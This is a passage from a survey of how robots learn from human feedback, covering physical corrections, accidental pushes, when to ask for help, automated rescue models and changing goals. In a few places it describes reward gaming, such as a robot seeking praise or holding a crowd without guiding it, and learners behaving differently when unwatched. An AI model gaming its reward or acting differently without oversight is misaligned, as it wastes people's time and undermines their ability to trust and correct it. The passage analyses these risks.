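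In simulation, updating every weight and updating only one performed identically when the person pushed perfectly. When the person also tended to pull the cup towards their own body by mistake, they had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps if it updated every weight and 3.56 if it updated only one.

Twelve people then tried both rules on the physical arm. When both the cup's height and its angle were wrong, the one-at-a-time rule learned a more accurate objective. When only the height was wrong, the rule protected the angle, which was already right, but learned the height significantly less well. It made fewer updates in the wrong direction on both tasks, and people noticed that they had less to undo. But they didn't push the robot for significantly less time or with significantly less force, and they didn't feel that they had taught it more successfully. They also knew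 which rule the robot was using, which may have affected how they pushed and how they rated it.

The rule limits how much a robot can learn from an accidental bump, but the robot still learns something. A bump always changes some feature more than the others, and the robot will update that one.

### When no objective the robot knows explains the push

The owner may also push for a reason the robot cannot represent. Suppose the robot's only features are path length and closeness to the table. She shoves the arm sideways, away from her child, and the arm drops a little. A robot that has to explain every push with those features may conclude she wants the cup lower.

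Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot first ask whether any objective it can represent explains the push well. It calculates the gentlest push, $u^*$, that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares this with the actual push, $u$:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

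$\hat\beta$ is the robot's *situational confidence*, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is again the penalty on effort. If the owner wanted the cup lower and pushed straight down with a strength of 5, the gentlest push with the same effect might have a strength of 4.9, so the difference between the squares is about 1. If she pushed sideways with the same strength, a downward push of 1 might have lowered the cup by the same small amount, and the difference is 24. The robot's confidence is then about 24 times lower, because she would have used far more effort than she needed to ask for a lower cup.

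The robot still has to know how low is too low. To find out, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people who were each trying to correct a particular feature. They then calculated what the confidence would have been if the robot had known about that feature and if it hadn't. Confidence was significantly higher when it had. From these recordings, the robot can turn a new value of $\hat\beta$ into a probability that the push concerns something it knows about. It combines this with how well the change in features fits its objective, which gives a probability $p$. The update becomes

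$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \alpha\, p\left[\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\right]$$

(The original equation has a minus sign because it treats the weights as costs, while this version treats them as rewards.) If $p$ is 1, the robot makes the full update, but if $p$ is 0.1, the change of 0.2 in the weight on closeness shrinks to 0.02. Since $p$ depends on the new weights, the robot has to solve the equation numerically.

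Another 12 people corrected a robot arm that either used this method or always made the full update. When the robot lacked the feature they cared about, the new method left it significantly closer to the desired behaviour. When it had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. People also reported less unintended learning with the new method, although they didn't think the robot completed the task or understood them any better. This makes sense because a robot with no notion of a child's safety still can't learn the right lesson from the sideways push, even if it avoids learning the wrong one.

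The method can also assign high confidence to the wrong objective. In a related test with demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep a cup away from their own bodies, an objective the robot couldn't represent. Some of the demonstrated paths also happened to stay clear of a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people wanted to protect the laptop. More varied demonstrations helped, but the problem gets worse as the robot's set of possible objectives grows, because a large enough set will contain some explanation for almost any single push.

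Situational confidence doesn't measure whether the person meant to push. An elbow that accidentally knocks the arm straight down lowers it very efficiently, so the robot would have high confidence and learn fully from the contact. A clumsy push by an owner who does want the cup lower may look inefficient. To recognise an accident, the robot needs other evidence, such as how the force rises and falls.

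### Was the push deliberate?

Suppose that 70% of the pushes on the owner's robot are deliberate. A push is short and sharp with probability 0.1 if it is deliberate and 0.8 if it is accidental. The robot has just felt a short, sharp push. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this one was deliberate is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.07}{0.31} \approx 0.23$$

The robot could scale its update by this probability, so that the weight on closeness rises by about 0.05 instead of 0.2. Or it could decide whether to learn from the push at all, based on how much extra work each error would make for the owner. Suppose she needs two corrections to undo what the robot learns from a bump, but only one more push if it ignores a deliberate one. If $p$ is now the probability that the push was deliberate, she should expect to make $2(1-p)$ extra corrections if the robot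 learns and $p$ if it ignores the push. The robot should learn only if $p$ is above two thirds, so it should ignore this push.

The robot should still remember a push it ignores, because an owner whose correction has had no effect will often try again. Suppose a second push in the same direction follows within a few seconds half the time if the first was deliberate, and 5% of the time if it was accidental. After a second push, the probability that the first was deliberate rises from 0.23 to about 0.74, and the robot should now learn from it. A robot that remembers ignored pushes can therefore be fairly cautious about learning from the first one. This memory would also help if the owner had changed her mind and her first pushes looked like noise.

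This result depends heavily on the assumption that 70% of pushes are deliberate. If 95% were, the same short, sharp push would have a 70% chance of being deliberate, and the robot should learn from it the first time. A robot that lives with one careful adult should therefore be quicker to treat a push as deliberate than one in a crowded family kitchen.

*A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (Lippi, Gillini and colleagues, 2021) trains one neural network to detect when a person is touching a seven-jointed robot arm, and a second to classify the contact as intentional or accidental. The second network uses changes in the strength of the contact force over time and ignores the force's direction. The robot estimates the force from sensors in its joints, and a camera helps it locate the contact. It also subtracts the force that its own task should produce,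 so that wiping a table doesn't count as human contact.

The second network was right about 90% of the time for the person who had supplied its training data and about 82% of the time for four other people. It was scored on each fiftieth of a second separately, and some of the errors come from the first moments of a contact, before it has enough data to judge. In demonstrations, the robot recognised an intentional contact within about a second. That is fast enough for many purposes, but a robot that updates its objective during a push would have to delay the update until the network had classified the contact.

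The researchers gathered the accidental contacts specifically for training, so these may differ from the bumps of people who have forgotten that the robot is there. The training data also contained equal amounts of both kinds of contact. A network trained this way tends to estimate probabilities as though half of all contacts were accidental, which for the short, sharp push above would give 0.11 instead of 0.23. A designer should adjust for the actual proportion of accidental contacts in the robot's home.

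Lippi and colleagues use the classification to decide how the arm should move, not what it should learn. If the contact is accidental, the arm retreats to a safer distance. If a person deliberately takes hold of its hand, the arm follows their movement. If they push elsewhere on the arm, it changes its posture while keeping its hand in place. Separating movement from learning is sensible because the robot should yield immediately when an elbow bumps it, but can take longer to decide whether to learn from the contact.

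Mistaken key presses and misplaced praise involve no physical force that the robot could analyse, so it has to judge the feedback by its results. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) takes this approach with an algorithm called REPaIR, which learns from rewards in the environment as well as from a teacher, and gradually estimates how to correct the teacher's feedback. In simulations and on a physical robot, REPaIR did as well as or better than existing methods that had no exact information about the teacher's reliability. The environment's rewards provide a check on the teacher, much as the demonstrations behind RIFT's prior policy helped it withstand mistaken stops. If the owner is the only source of reward, the robot can compare her feedback only with her earlier feedback, and a mistake she makes consistently will look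 like a preference.

### Deliberate contact that teaches nothing

Some deliberate pushes give a robot nothing useful to learn. In 2015, Brščić and colleagues described how children in a shopping centre persistently obstructed a robot moving among visitors. Some insulted it, and some kicked or punched it. A classifier that separated intentional from accidental contact would label all of this intentional. Situational confidence wouldn't reliably help either, since a child who shoves a robot straight backwards is pushing quite efficiently. If the robot treated these contacts as corrections, it might learn to stay out of the main corridor.

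Brščić and colleagues built a statistical model of when children abuse a robot, without trying to interpret the abuse as feedback. They combined this model with a simulation of how pedestrians move, so that the robot could predict abuse and leave before it started. This reduced the abuse in a real shopping centre.

It also means the robot avoids people who are likely to block it, which would be a fault if those people had good reasons to stop it. A child standing in front of a robot might be playing, or might be keeping it away from a younger brother. The designer therefore has to decide whose contact counts as teaching. The robot should still stop for everyone, including people whose pushes it doesn't learn from.

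### What the timing of a correction adds

When someone takes hold of the robot is another clue. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections from 120 people who watched an arm put blocks into matching holes. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off or at a hole of the wrong colour. The researchers trained a network to predict when people would step in, using seven measures of the arm's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal and how easily an observer could tell where it was going. This network predicted corrections better than one that used only the path's efficiency, the usual assumption in earlier work.

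They then used the prediction in reverse, to infer the person's goal from when they intervened. If somebody grabs the arm early as it moves towards the blue hole, that timing is more likely under some goals than others. Combining the timing with where the person took hold and which way they first moved the arm gave a better estimate of the goal than timing alone or position and direction alone. This held only when the analysis left out corrections in the last tenth of the motion. When those were included, adding timing made the estimate worse than using position and direction alone. Timing also didn't help once the person had finished the correction, because people usually let go of the arm very near the right hole.

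The same kind of model might help a robot recognise accidental contact. An elbow can hit the arm at any time, whereas a correction is more likely when the motion looks wrong, so a push during a faultless delivery is more likely to be an accident. Wang and colleagues didn't test this. In an earlier analysis of the same study, they found that people tended to step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent, so a push during good motion may still be deliberate. A robot that hadn't noticed its own mistake could also dismiss a justified push, for example from someone who had seen a child on the floor.

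### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Pushes are ambiguous partly because moving a robot's arm changes several things at once. If the owner drags the arm away from her laptop, she also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that she move the laptop instead. The robot repeats the same motion while she rearranges the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the robot's path hasn't changed, the object she moved must be what mattered.

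The FERRET system learns from corrections in which a person moves either the robot or an object near it. In one test, a cup stood next to a laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of the models tested could learn this from corrections that moved the robot, because moving away from one object also meant moving away from the other. When the corrections moved the laptop instead, one version of FERRET learned something close to the right rule. Two other versions learned to avoid too wide an area, and an older method failed to connect the rule with the laptop.

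Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves and have not yet studied how other people would choose between moving the robot and moving the scene. Their approach also assumes that a person who rearranges objects does so to teach the robot. This is reasonable in the virtual scene where they collect these corrections. In a kitchen, however, an owner who picks up her laptop probably wants to use it, and a robot that treated every moved object as a correction would often learn from actions that weren't meant to teach it.

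### Passers-by

People who walk past a robot, stand in its way or borrow the object it was about to grasp are usually not teaching it anything, but the robot still has to respond. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this called TRIP. A large AI model supervises the robot by choosing what to do next, and a trained policy carries out the movement. The supervisor takes seconds to make each decision and would normally get no new information until the policy had finished. TRIP has it write a short program, called a tripwire, that monitors the cameras while the policy runs. If a person comes too close, for example, the program stops the robot and then calls the supervisor, which can have the robot wait, back away or continue with a new tripwire.

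The researchers tested TRIP in 168 simulated kitchen scenes with an animated person who blocked the robot's route, moved its objects, closed doors or worked nearby. Touching the person counted as failure. Without supervision, the strongest policy completed 61.9% of the tasks with nobody there and 20.8% with the person present. The table compares ways of supervising that policy. "Safety" is the share of runs without contact in the 150 scenes that at least one of the main methods could solve with nobody there.

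| Supervision | Tasks completed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor decides only between movements | 31.0% | 61.3% |
| TRIP, with tripwires rewritten as needed | 38.7% | 81.3% |
| TRIP, keeping its first tripwire | 33.3% | 61.3% |
| Fixed rule: hold still while the person is within 0.6 metres | 16.1% | 86.0% |

The last two rows show why the supervisor has to keep updating what it monitors. A person chopping vegetables beside the robot may be no problem until they reach towards it. The fixed rule was slightly safer than TRIP, but mainly because the robot spent so much time standing still.

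The simulation paused while the supervisor and the tripwire were computing, which made the task easier. There were no such pauses in the tests on a physical arm, which had to hang up a mug or a towel while somebody blocked its path or temporarily took the object away. TRIP succeeded in 25 of 40 trials, compared with five for the supervisor without tripwires and one for the policy alone. A tripwire check took about a quarter of a second, while a decision by the supervisor took 4.3 seconds on average. However, the person in every trial was one of the researchers and always put the object back.

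TRIP treats all these events as facts about the present situation and doesn't retrain the policy, so a passer-by can't corrupt what the robot has learned. For the same reason, an owner who takes a mug away because it is cracked can't teach the policy to leave it alone, and may have to take it away again the next day.

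## When should a robot ask for feedback, and when should it leave people alone?

An owner who has to take the same cracked mug away from her robot every morning would probably rather it had asked about that mug once, but not about every mug. Feedback helps the robot but takes its owner's time and attention, so an algorithm that accounts only for the benefit will ask too often.

A robot that depends on people for reward has another reason to bother them. If it gets a reward of 1 each time its owner says "good", and nothing while she is out in the garden, it can get more reward by carrying cups out to show her than by clearing the table.

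### The museum robot and its crowd

*MINERVA* (Thrun, Bennewitz and colleagues, 1999) describes Minerva, a robot that guided visitors around a Smithsonian museum for two weeks and met thousands of people. According to Broekens, in *ROBOT LEARNING FROM FEEDBACK*, it became a better guide by using the number of people present as its learning signal. This is convenient because visitors don't have to press anything, and the lack of an audience is a clear sign that the guide is doing something wrong.

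But the signal rewards a robot for keeping a crowd, whether or not it guides them. Suppose a tour holds 15 people for ten minutes. After they leave, the robot needs five minutes to gather the next group, with an average of three people nearby. Its average audience over the whole cycle is 11. If it could hold 15 people at the entrance with jokes, it would get more reward by never starting a tour. The count also includes visitors who are only looking at the exhibit behind the robot. Broekens says one of the field's unsolved problems is how to tell whether feedback is meant for the robot.

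Minerva travelled more than 44 km in those two weeks, so it evidently didn't stay at the entrance. But such a signal doesn't discourage a robot from wasting people's time. A designer could penalize the robot for each minute a visitor spends with it, but would then have to decide how much that minute is worth.

### When is an answer worth the interruption?

A robot should generally ask when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the burden of asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applies this rule to a robot that has just failed at a task and has a prepared repair for each possible cause. The paper measures burden in retries. The right repair counts as 1, the wrong one as 11 because the robot has to undo it and start again, and a question as 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause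 5% of the time.

If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability $p$, the expected costs are

$$\text{act: } p + 11(1-p) = 11 - 10p$$
$$\text{ask: } 3 + 0.8 + 0.15(11-10p) + 0.05 \times 11 = 6 - 1.5p$$

The robot should ask when the probability $p$ that its diagnosis is right is below about 0.59. Suppose our robot has dropped a cup. If its diagnoses are right 40% of the time, the expected loss is 7.0 from acting and 5.4 from asking, so it should ask. At 80%, the expected loss is 3.0 from acting and 4.8 from asking, so it should leave its owner alone. The threshold also depends on what she is doing, because that affects the loss from interrupting her with a question. If that loss is only 1, the robot should ask whenever $p$ is below 0.82. If it is 6, the threshold falls to 0.24, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask.

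Pathak and Krishna tested six openly available AI models that interpret images and text, using simulated failures with known causes. The models did not change how often they asked questions when the penalty for asking changed fourfold. Their stated confidence also did not predict whether they were right. The researchers therefore recommend deciding when a robot should ask based on its measured accuracy rather than its stated confidence.

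A robot should also check its own sensors before it interrupts anybody, because the sensors may be an easier source of information than its owner. When a simulated arm let an object slip, a classifier could identify the cause 99% of the time from force measurements, but no method that used camera images did better than 55%. Four of the six models began to beat simple guessing once they received the force data as text.

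How uncertain a robot should be before it asks a question also depends on how recently it asked the last one. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot asks only when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds a threshold, which is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. Suppose the threshold starts at 0.8 bits and falls by 0.1 a minute to a minimum of 0.2. If two shelves are equally likely to be the right one, the robot's uncertainty is 1 bit, so it can ask again immediately. If it is 95% sure of one shelf, its uncertainty is 0.29 bits, and it has to wait about five minutes.

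*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) gives a related rule for when to stop. The robot subtracts a penalty for each question from the information it expects to gain, and stops when even the best question scores below zero. In simulations reported in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), this rule stopped the questions at a nearly optimal point. However, the penalty in those tests measured how hard a question was to interpret, not how much it disturbed anyone. Information is also an imperfect measure of value, since a question about which way the cup handles should point may be very informative even if the owner doesn't care about the answer.

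### Will the person's help be any use?

These rules need an estimate of how good the help will be, which varies between people and situations. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot exploring tunnel-like spaces to decide when to call a remote operator. Its network learned to predict how much progress the robot would make with and without the operator's help. The learned policy explored better, made more progress per alert and reduced the operator's workload compared with a fixed rule that called for help whenever the robot had stalled for several seconds.

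The training reward protects the operator's time less than these results suggest. A step of progress without an alert earns 1, while an alert that leads to help and then progress earns between 6 and 11, with nothing subtracted for the interruption. A robot with a quick and skilful operator could therefore earn more by calling for help it doesn't need. The reward does penalise alerts that lead to unhelpful interventions, and alerts that nobody answers when the robot was making progress anyway.

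A robot can also ask too rarely. Jiang and colleagues point out that operators who seldom hear from a robot can lose track of its situation, which presumably makes their help worse when the robot needs it.

### Choosing the form of the question

A robot can save its owner effort by asking for a different kind of feedback. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) study a robot that knows its task but not which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. It can ask the person to approve an action, choose the safer of two actions, demonstrate a safe one, or correct the robot as it moves. For some formats, it can also ask how severe the damage would be.

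Their model gives each feedback format a probability that the person will respond and a measure of the effort a response takes. The robot favours formats that have taught it a lot, that the person is likely to answer and that take little effort. It also gives a bonus to formats it has rarely received, so that it doesn't dismiss one too early.

Suppose an approval takes the owner 1 unit of effort and she gives one 90% of the time, while a correction takes 4 units and she gives one 60% of the time. If a correction is worth 0.8 to the robot and an approval 0.1, the expected gain per unit of effort is 0.6 × 0.8 / 4 = 0.12 for a correction and 0.09 for an approval, so the robot should ask for a correction. Once the robot has learned the main lessons and a correction is worth only 0.4, the correction's expected gain falls to 0.06 per unit of effort, and an approval becomes the better request.

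The robot also has to choose what to ask about. It groups similar situations, such as those with a vase on a hard floor, and asks more questions about groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. Each round of questions uses part of a fixed budget.

In four simulated tasks, the method caused about as much damage as the best alternative, or less, but it could be too cautious. In the vase task, its average cost of reaching the goal was 63, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored vases and 54 for one that knew the true penalties. Corrections were the most efficient single format, but they require somebody to watch the robot constantly. Mixing formats usually helped, and the best order differed between tasks.

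The researchers simulated the feedback in three of the four tasks and used existing recordings of people's play and eye movements in the fourth, the video game Freeway, so nobody answered the robot's questions live. The method assumes that answers are immediate and accurate, and that the robot already knows how likely a person is to answer and how much each request burdens them. It also assumes that the chance of an answer never changes, but a real owner is less likely to demonstrate a task when her hands are busy.

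### What should the robot do when nobody is watching?

A robot can keep working while its owner is away, but nobody will stop it from breaking a cup. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) extend policy shaping in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, suggesting that the robot experiment while a person is watching and otherwise rely on trusted actions. When watched, the robot chooses actions the person hasn't seen yet half the time and actions that have received more praise than punishment the other half. When nobody is watching, it sticks to the praised actions where it can.

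The gridworld learners took a shortcut when their supervisor was absent. This robot also behaves differently when it is alone, but it becomes more careful.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that pushed a cup to a spot on the edge of a table. When a simulated teacher watched 20 of the 100 attempts, the total reward was 44% higher than with ordinary policy shaping. The advantage fell to 26% when the teacher watched half the attempts and 6% when the teacher watched all of them, so the method helps most when the teacher can watch only a few attempts.

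The results on a physical robot are much weaker. Fourteen people took part, but the analysis covers ten, each of whom taught only one version of the robot. The new method's average reward was slightly higher, but the difference was far from significant. The researchers decided in advance when people would watch the robot and sent them behind a curtain the rest of the time. A household robot would have to work out whether its owner was watching or just in the room. If it was alone and reached a situation where its owner had never praised anything, it would go back to experimenting.

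### Feedback that arrives late from many people

Sharing the work among strangers can also reduce the burden on one teacher. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) describes GEAR, a system that lets a robot practise without supervision. People on the internet occasionally compare two situations the robot has been in and choose the one closer to the goal.

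These answers remain useful when they arrive late, because if one position was closer to the kitchen than another, that is still true an hour later. A "no" that arrives an hour late is almost useless because the robot can't tell which movement it refers to. GEAR uses the answers to estimate how far each situation is from the goal. The robot then goes to a promising situation that it can probably reach and explores from there. It learns the movements from its own experience, by treating wherever it ended up as a place it had meant to reach. The answers only guide its exploration, so occasional wrong ones do limited damage.

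A small wheeled robot learned to cross a living room with 453 comparisons from 40 people over eight hours, or about one comparison a minute. A robot arm learned to push a bowl with 200 comparisons from 22 people in an hour. Each robot also started with about ten demonstrations.

Crowds work well for these tasks because anyone can see which position is closer to a known goal. But crowd workers don't know which shelf a particular owner prefers, and the owner may not want strangers to see images of her kitchen. Late feedback also can't prevent an accident, and Balsells and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's exploration can be unsafe.

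### Asking about the unclear part of the objective

If a robot only says "Please show me again", the next demonstration may have the same gap. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot says what it is unsure about. Suppose its owner keeps a cup upright in every demonstration but passes her laptop at widely varying distances. The distance may not matter to her, or she may have been concentrating on the cup. For each feature, the robot compares the variation in the demonstrations with what it would expect if the person were controlling that feature and if she weren't. It then asks for new demonstrations with a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop".

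When the robot learns from the new demonstrations, it gives more weight to the feature it named and less to the others. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

Twelve people tried this with a physical arm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on average when the robot gave explanations. It got slightly worse when the robot gave no guidance (−0.018) or showed its current motion first (−0.016). Without the special weighting, it also got worse with explanations (−0.017). With the weighting applied in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the weighting, which relies on an assumption about what the teacher was paying attention to. The robot can safely make that assumption only if it has told the teacher where to look.

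The questions didn't make teaching noticeably easier, and people reported a similar workload in all three conditions. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred to see the robot's motion, and two preferred no guidance. In this study, the explanation always named the right feature. A robot that asked about the laptop when the problem was the child on the floor would waste its owner's effort, and might then rely on the new demonstrations for the wrong reason.

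### Letting a model do the rescuing

People who train robots with live takeovers spend much of their time rescuing attempts that are harmless but going nowhere. *UniIntervene* hands most of these rescues to a trained model. The model estimates the value $V_t$ of the robot's situation, from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at success, and calculates

$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^i \left[\epsilon - (V_{t-i} - V_{t-i-1})\right]$$

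Here $\epsilon$ is the expected progress per step, $K$ is the number of recent steps considered, and $\gamma_r$ gives older steps less weight. Suppose the expected progress is 0.02 per step, but the value has stayed at 0.3 for five steps. Ignoring $\gamma_r$, the risk is 0.7 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.07. If the value had risen by 0.03 per step instead, the risk would be negative.

When the risk is high enough, the model searches a memory of past rescues for a similar failure and steers the robot towards the better situation that followed. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people similarly stepped in when progress stalled.

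*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the successor, learns during training whether to leave the robot alone, steer it back towards a successful demonstration, or run a program of prepared movements. It also withholds help at regular intervals to test what the robot can do by itself. Each system's researchers compared it with HIL-SERL, in which a person does all the rescuing, on five tasks with a physical arm. Three of the tasks were the same in both comparisons.

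| Method | First comparison: success | First: steps under human control | Second comparison: success | Second: steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | – | – | 89.7% | 0.8% |

*UniIntervene* reports 57% less human intervention than HIL-SERL and an 8.6% higher success rate. Both percentages are relative to HIL-SERL's figures, and the rise in success amounts to seven percentage points. That rise disappeared in the second comparison, but human intervention fell in both.

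UniIntervene++ needed almost no human control, but the robot still had help for 56% of its training steps, nearly all of it automated. On one task, the robot's own share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it learned. When the researchers removed the program of prepared movements, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Some of the human effort had therefore shifted from rescuing the robot to preparing the automated help. A person also remained available to override the robot for safety, and the percentages don't count time spent watching.

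### What a stand-in cannot tell the robot

A model can take over rescues because it has learned what progress towards a known goal looks like. *UniIntervene* labels each moment of a successful attempt by how much of the attempt's time has passed, and gives failed attempts a value of zero. A model trained this way on deliveries to the upper shelf would score a robot's approach to that shelf as excellent progress even if the owner now wanted the lower one, so it wouldn't stop the robot when she would have.

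The model also can't respond to dangers that its training data left out. *UniIntervene* acknowledges that people still need to handle rare and unsafe failures, that a poor value estimate can trigger a rescue too early or too late, and that the memory may not cover a new kind of failure. If the robot learns from the model's rescues, it can also learn the model's mistakes.

Fewer takeovers also give the owner fewer chances to notice such mistakes, and her silence is as ambiguous as that of Cobot's users. A designer could have the robot show her a random sample of the model's decisions, but checking them takes some of the attention the model was meant to save. If she checked 20 decisions and agreed with all of them, the model could still be wrong up to about 14% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. She would have to check about 100, and agree with them all, to lower that limit to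 3%.

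## What should a robot do when the objective changes during a run?

A robot has put cups on the upper shelf all morning, and its owner has praised every delivery. Then she takes a cup out of its gripper and puts it on the lower shelf. She may want all the cups there from now on. But she may also be trying out the lower shelf, be in a hurry and want the nearest shelf just for today, or have put the cup in the wrong place without thinking.

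The robot sees the same thing in all four cases, but it should respond differently to each. If the owner has a new goal, the morning's praise is out of date. If she is still working out what she wants, her later choices are probably better evidence than her earlier ones, and how her choices change is evidence too. If she is in a hurry, she will want the upper shelf again tomorrow, so the robot should remember both lessons and learn when each applies. If she made a mistake, the robot should carry on as before.

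Similar changes in feedback can have other causes. Teachers praise less as a robot improves, people bump into its arm, and a robot can change what its owner wants. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, lists goal switches, reversed preferences and changes in the reliability of feedback as separate kinds of change, and notes that a working system often faces several at once.

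The robot can also mistake an unfamiliar situation for a new objective. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes virtual drift, in which the robot meets new things but the right response to familiar ones stays the same, from real drift, in which the right response to familiar things changes. If the owner objects the first time the robot puts a wine glass on the upper shelf, the drift may be virtual, and the robot should still put cups there. If she objects when it puts a cup there, and she would have praised that an hour ago, the drift is probably real.

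### How soon should the robot believe in a new goal?

A robot can work out a person's goal by asking which goal would best explain their actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this as a model of how people understand each other. To follow a goal that may change, the robot also needs an estimate of how often changes happen. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, combine the two in a Bayesian filter:

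$$b_t(g) \propto P(\theta_t \mid g) \sum_{g'} P(g \mid g')\, b_{t-1}(g')$$

Here $b_t(g)$ is the robot's belief at step $t$ that the goal is $g$, and $\theta_t$ is what it has just observed. $P(g \mid g')$ is the chance that a person who had goal $g'$ one step ago now has goal $g$.

Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its owner wants cups on the upper shelf (goal A) rather than the lower one (goal B). She sometimes puts cups away herself. Under goal A she puts one cup in ten on the lower shelf by mistake, and under goal B she puts eight in ten there. The robot now sees her put two cups in a row on the lower shelf.

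If it assumes that goals never change, its belief in B after the first cup is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 0.07$$

and the second cup raises it to 0.39. If the robot allows a 5% chance of a switch at each step, it first adjusts its belief in B to 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059. The first cup then raises this to 0.33, and the second, after another adjustment, to 0.81. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of change:

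| Chance of a switch per step | Belief in B after one cup | Belief in B after two cups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.89 |

The fixed-goal robot also gets slower to respond the longer it works. Each cup that the owner puts on the upper shelf multiplies the odds in favour of A by 4.5. If the robot starts with no preference and sees ten such cups, it then needs to see eight on the lower shelf before it favours B. A robot that allows for a 5% chance of a switch never settles above about 98.5% confidence in A, however long she keeps using the upper shelf, so it can always change its mind quickly.

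The drawback is false alarms. Even if the owner still wants the upper shelf, she will put two cups in a row on the lower one about once in every hundred steps. A robot that switches shelves when its belief in B passes 80% would then switch by mistake. In a household that puts away 30 cups a day, this would happen about once every three days.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often she really changes her mind. If she does so only once in a thousand cups, a robot that knew this and had seen her behave normally for a while would be just 8% sure of B after the same two cups, so about 11 in 12 of these alarms would be false.

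The robot doesn't have to commit to either goal immediately. Jain and Argall studied a robot arm that helps a person steering it with a joystick, and they set the chance of a goal switch at 10%. The robot helps only if it rates one goal more than 30 percentage points likelier than the next. In experiments with 12 people who had never operated a robot arm, their filter inferred goals better than existing methods did. With a 10% setting, the two goals in the shelf example are almost equally likely after the first cup, so Jain and Argall's robot would wait for more evidence. A household robot could also ask which goal is right while it waits.

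### Which past actions still matter?

The filter updates its beliefs from one observation at a time, so once it has shifted towards a new goal, it has no record of which earlier actions were also steps towards that goal. This matters when tasks share steps. For example, someone who has chopped vegetables for a salad and then decides to make a stew will still use the vegetables.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, developed a method for handling objectives that change during a run and tested it on cooking. A person and a robot take turns doing one step of a recipe, but only the person knows which recipe it is. The robot has a list of 30 recipes and many possible step orders for each.

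The robot keeps several *candidate histories*, each a subset of the person's past actions that could all belong to one recipe. When the person takes another action, the robot adds it to every candidate. If at least one candidate still fits a recipe, the robot assumes the goal hasn't changed. Otherwise, it infers that the person has switched goals.

The robot then ranks the person's past actions by how many stored recipe sequences include them, and drops the least common until the rest could belong to a single recipe. For example, someone making a salad may have fetched apples, yogurt and lettuce before picking up chocolate. If no recipe uses both lettuce and chocolate, the robot drops the lettuce first, because apples and yogurt appear in more recipes. It then adds the chocolate to what remains. It keeps up to three such action histories, since it can't be sure which one is right.

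The robot also chooses actions that help reveal the new goal. For each possible action, it counts how many of the plausible recipes the action would help. It plans ahead and prefers sequences in which its own actions have high counts. Suppose a smoothie, a parfait and a bowl of oatmeal are all still possible, and all three need berries. Fetching the berries helps whichever one the person is making. Once the robot has fetched them, the person can't, so their next step is more likely to be one that only one or two of the recipes need, such as switching on the blender. Ghose and colleagues call steps like this *differentiating actions*.

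Full planning would take too long, so the robot looks only three actions ahead and considers the five most likely actions at each point. It adds up the scores across its candidate histories, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again after the person responds. Each decision takes two to five seconds. A classifier trained on 300,000 sample sequences estimates which recipe is most likely. It identified the right recipe for 86.8% of held-out sequences.

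Ghose and colleagues tested the method with three kinds of simulated person. One never changed their goal, one changed it once at a random point, and one changed it once and also made a mistake at 10% of steps. They tested all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes three times each. Without mistakes, a session took 28.7 steps on average.

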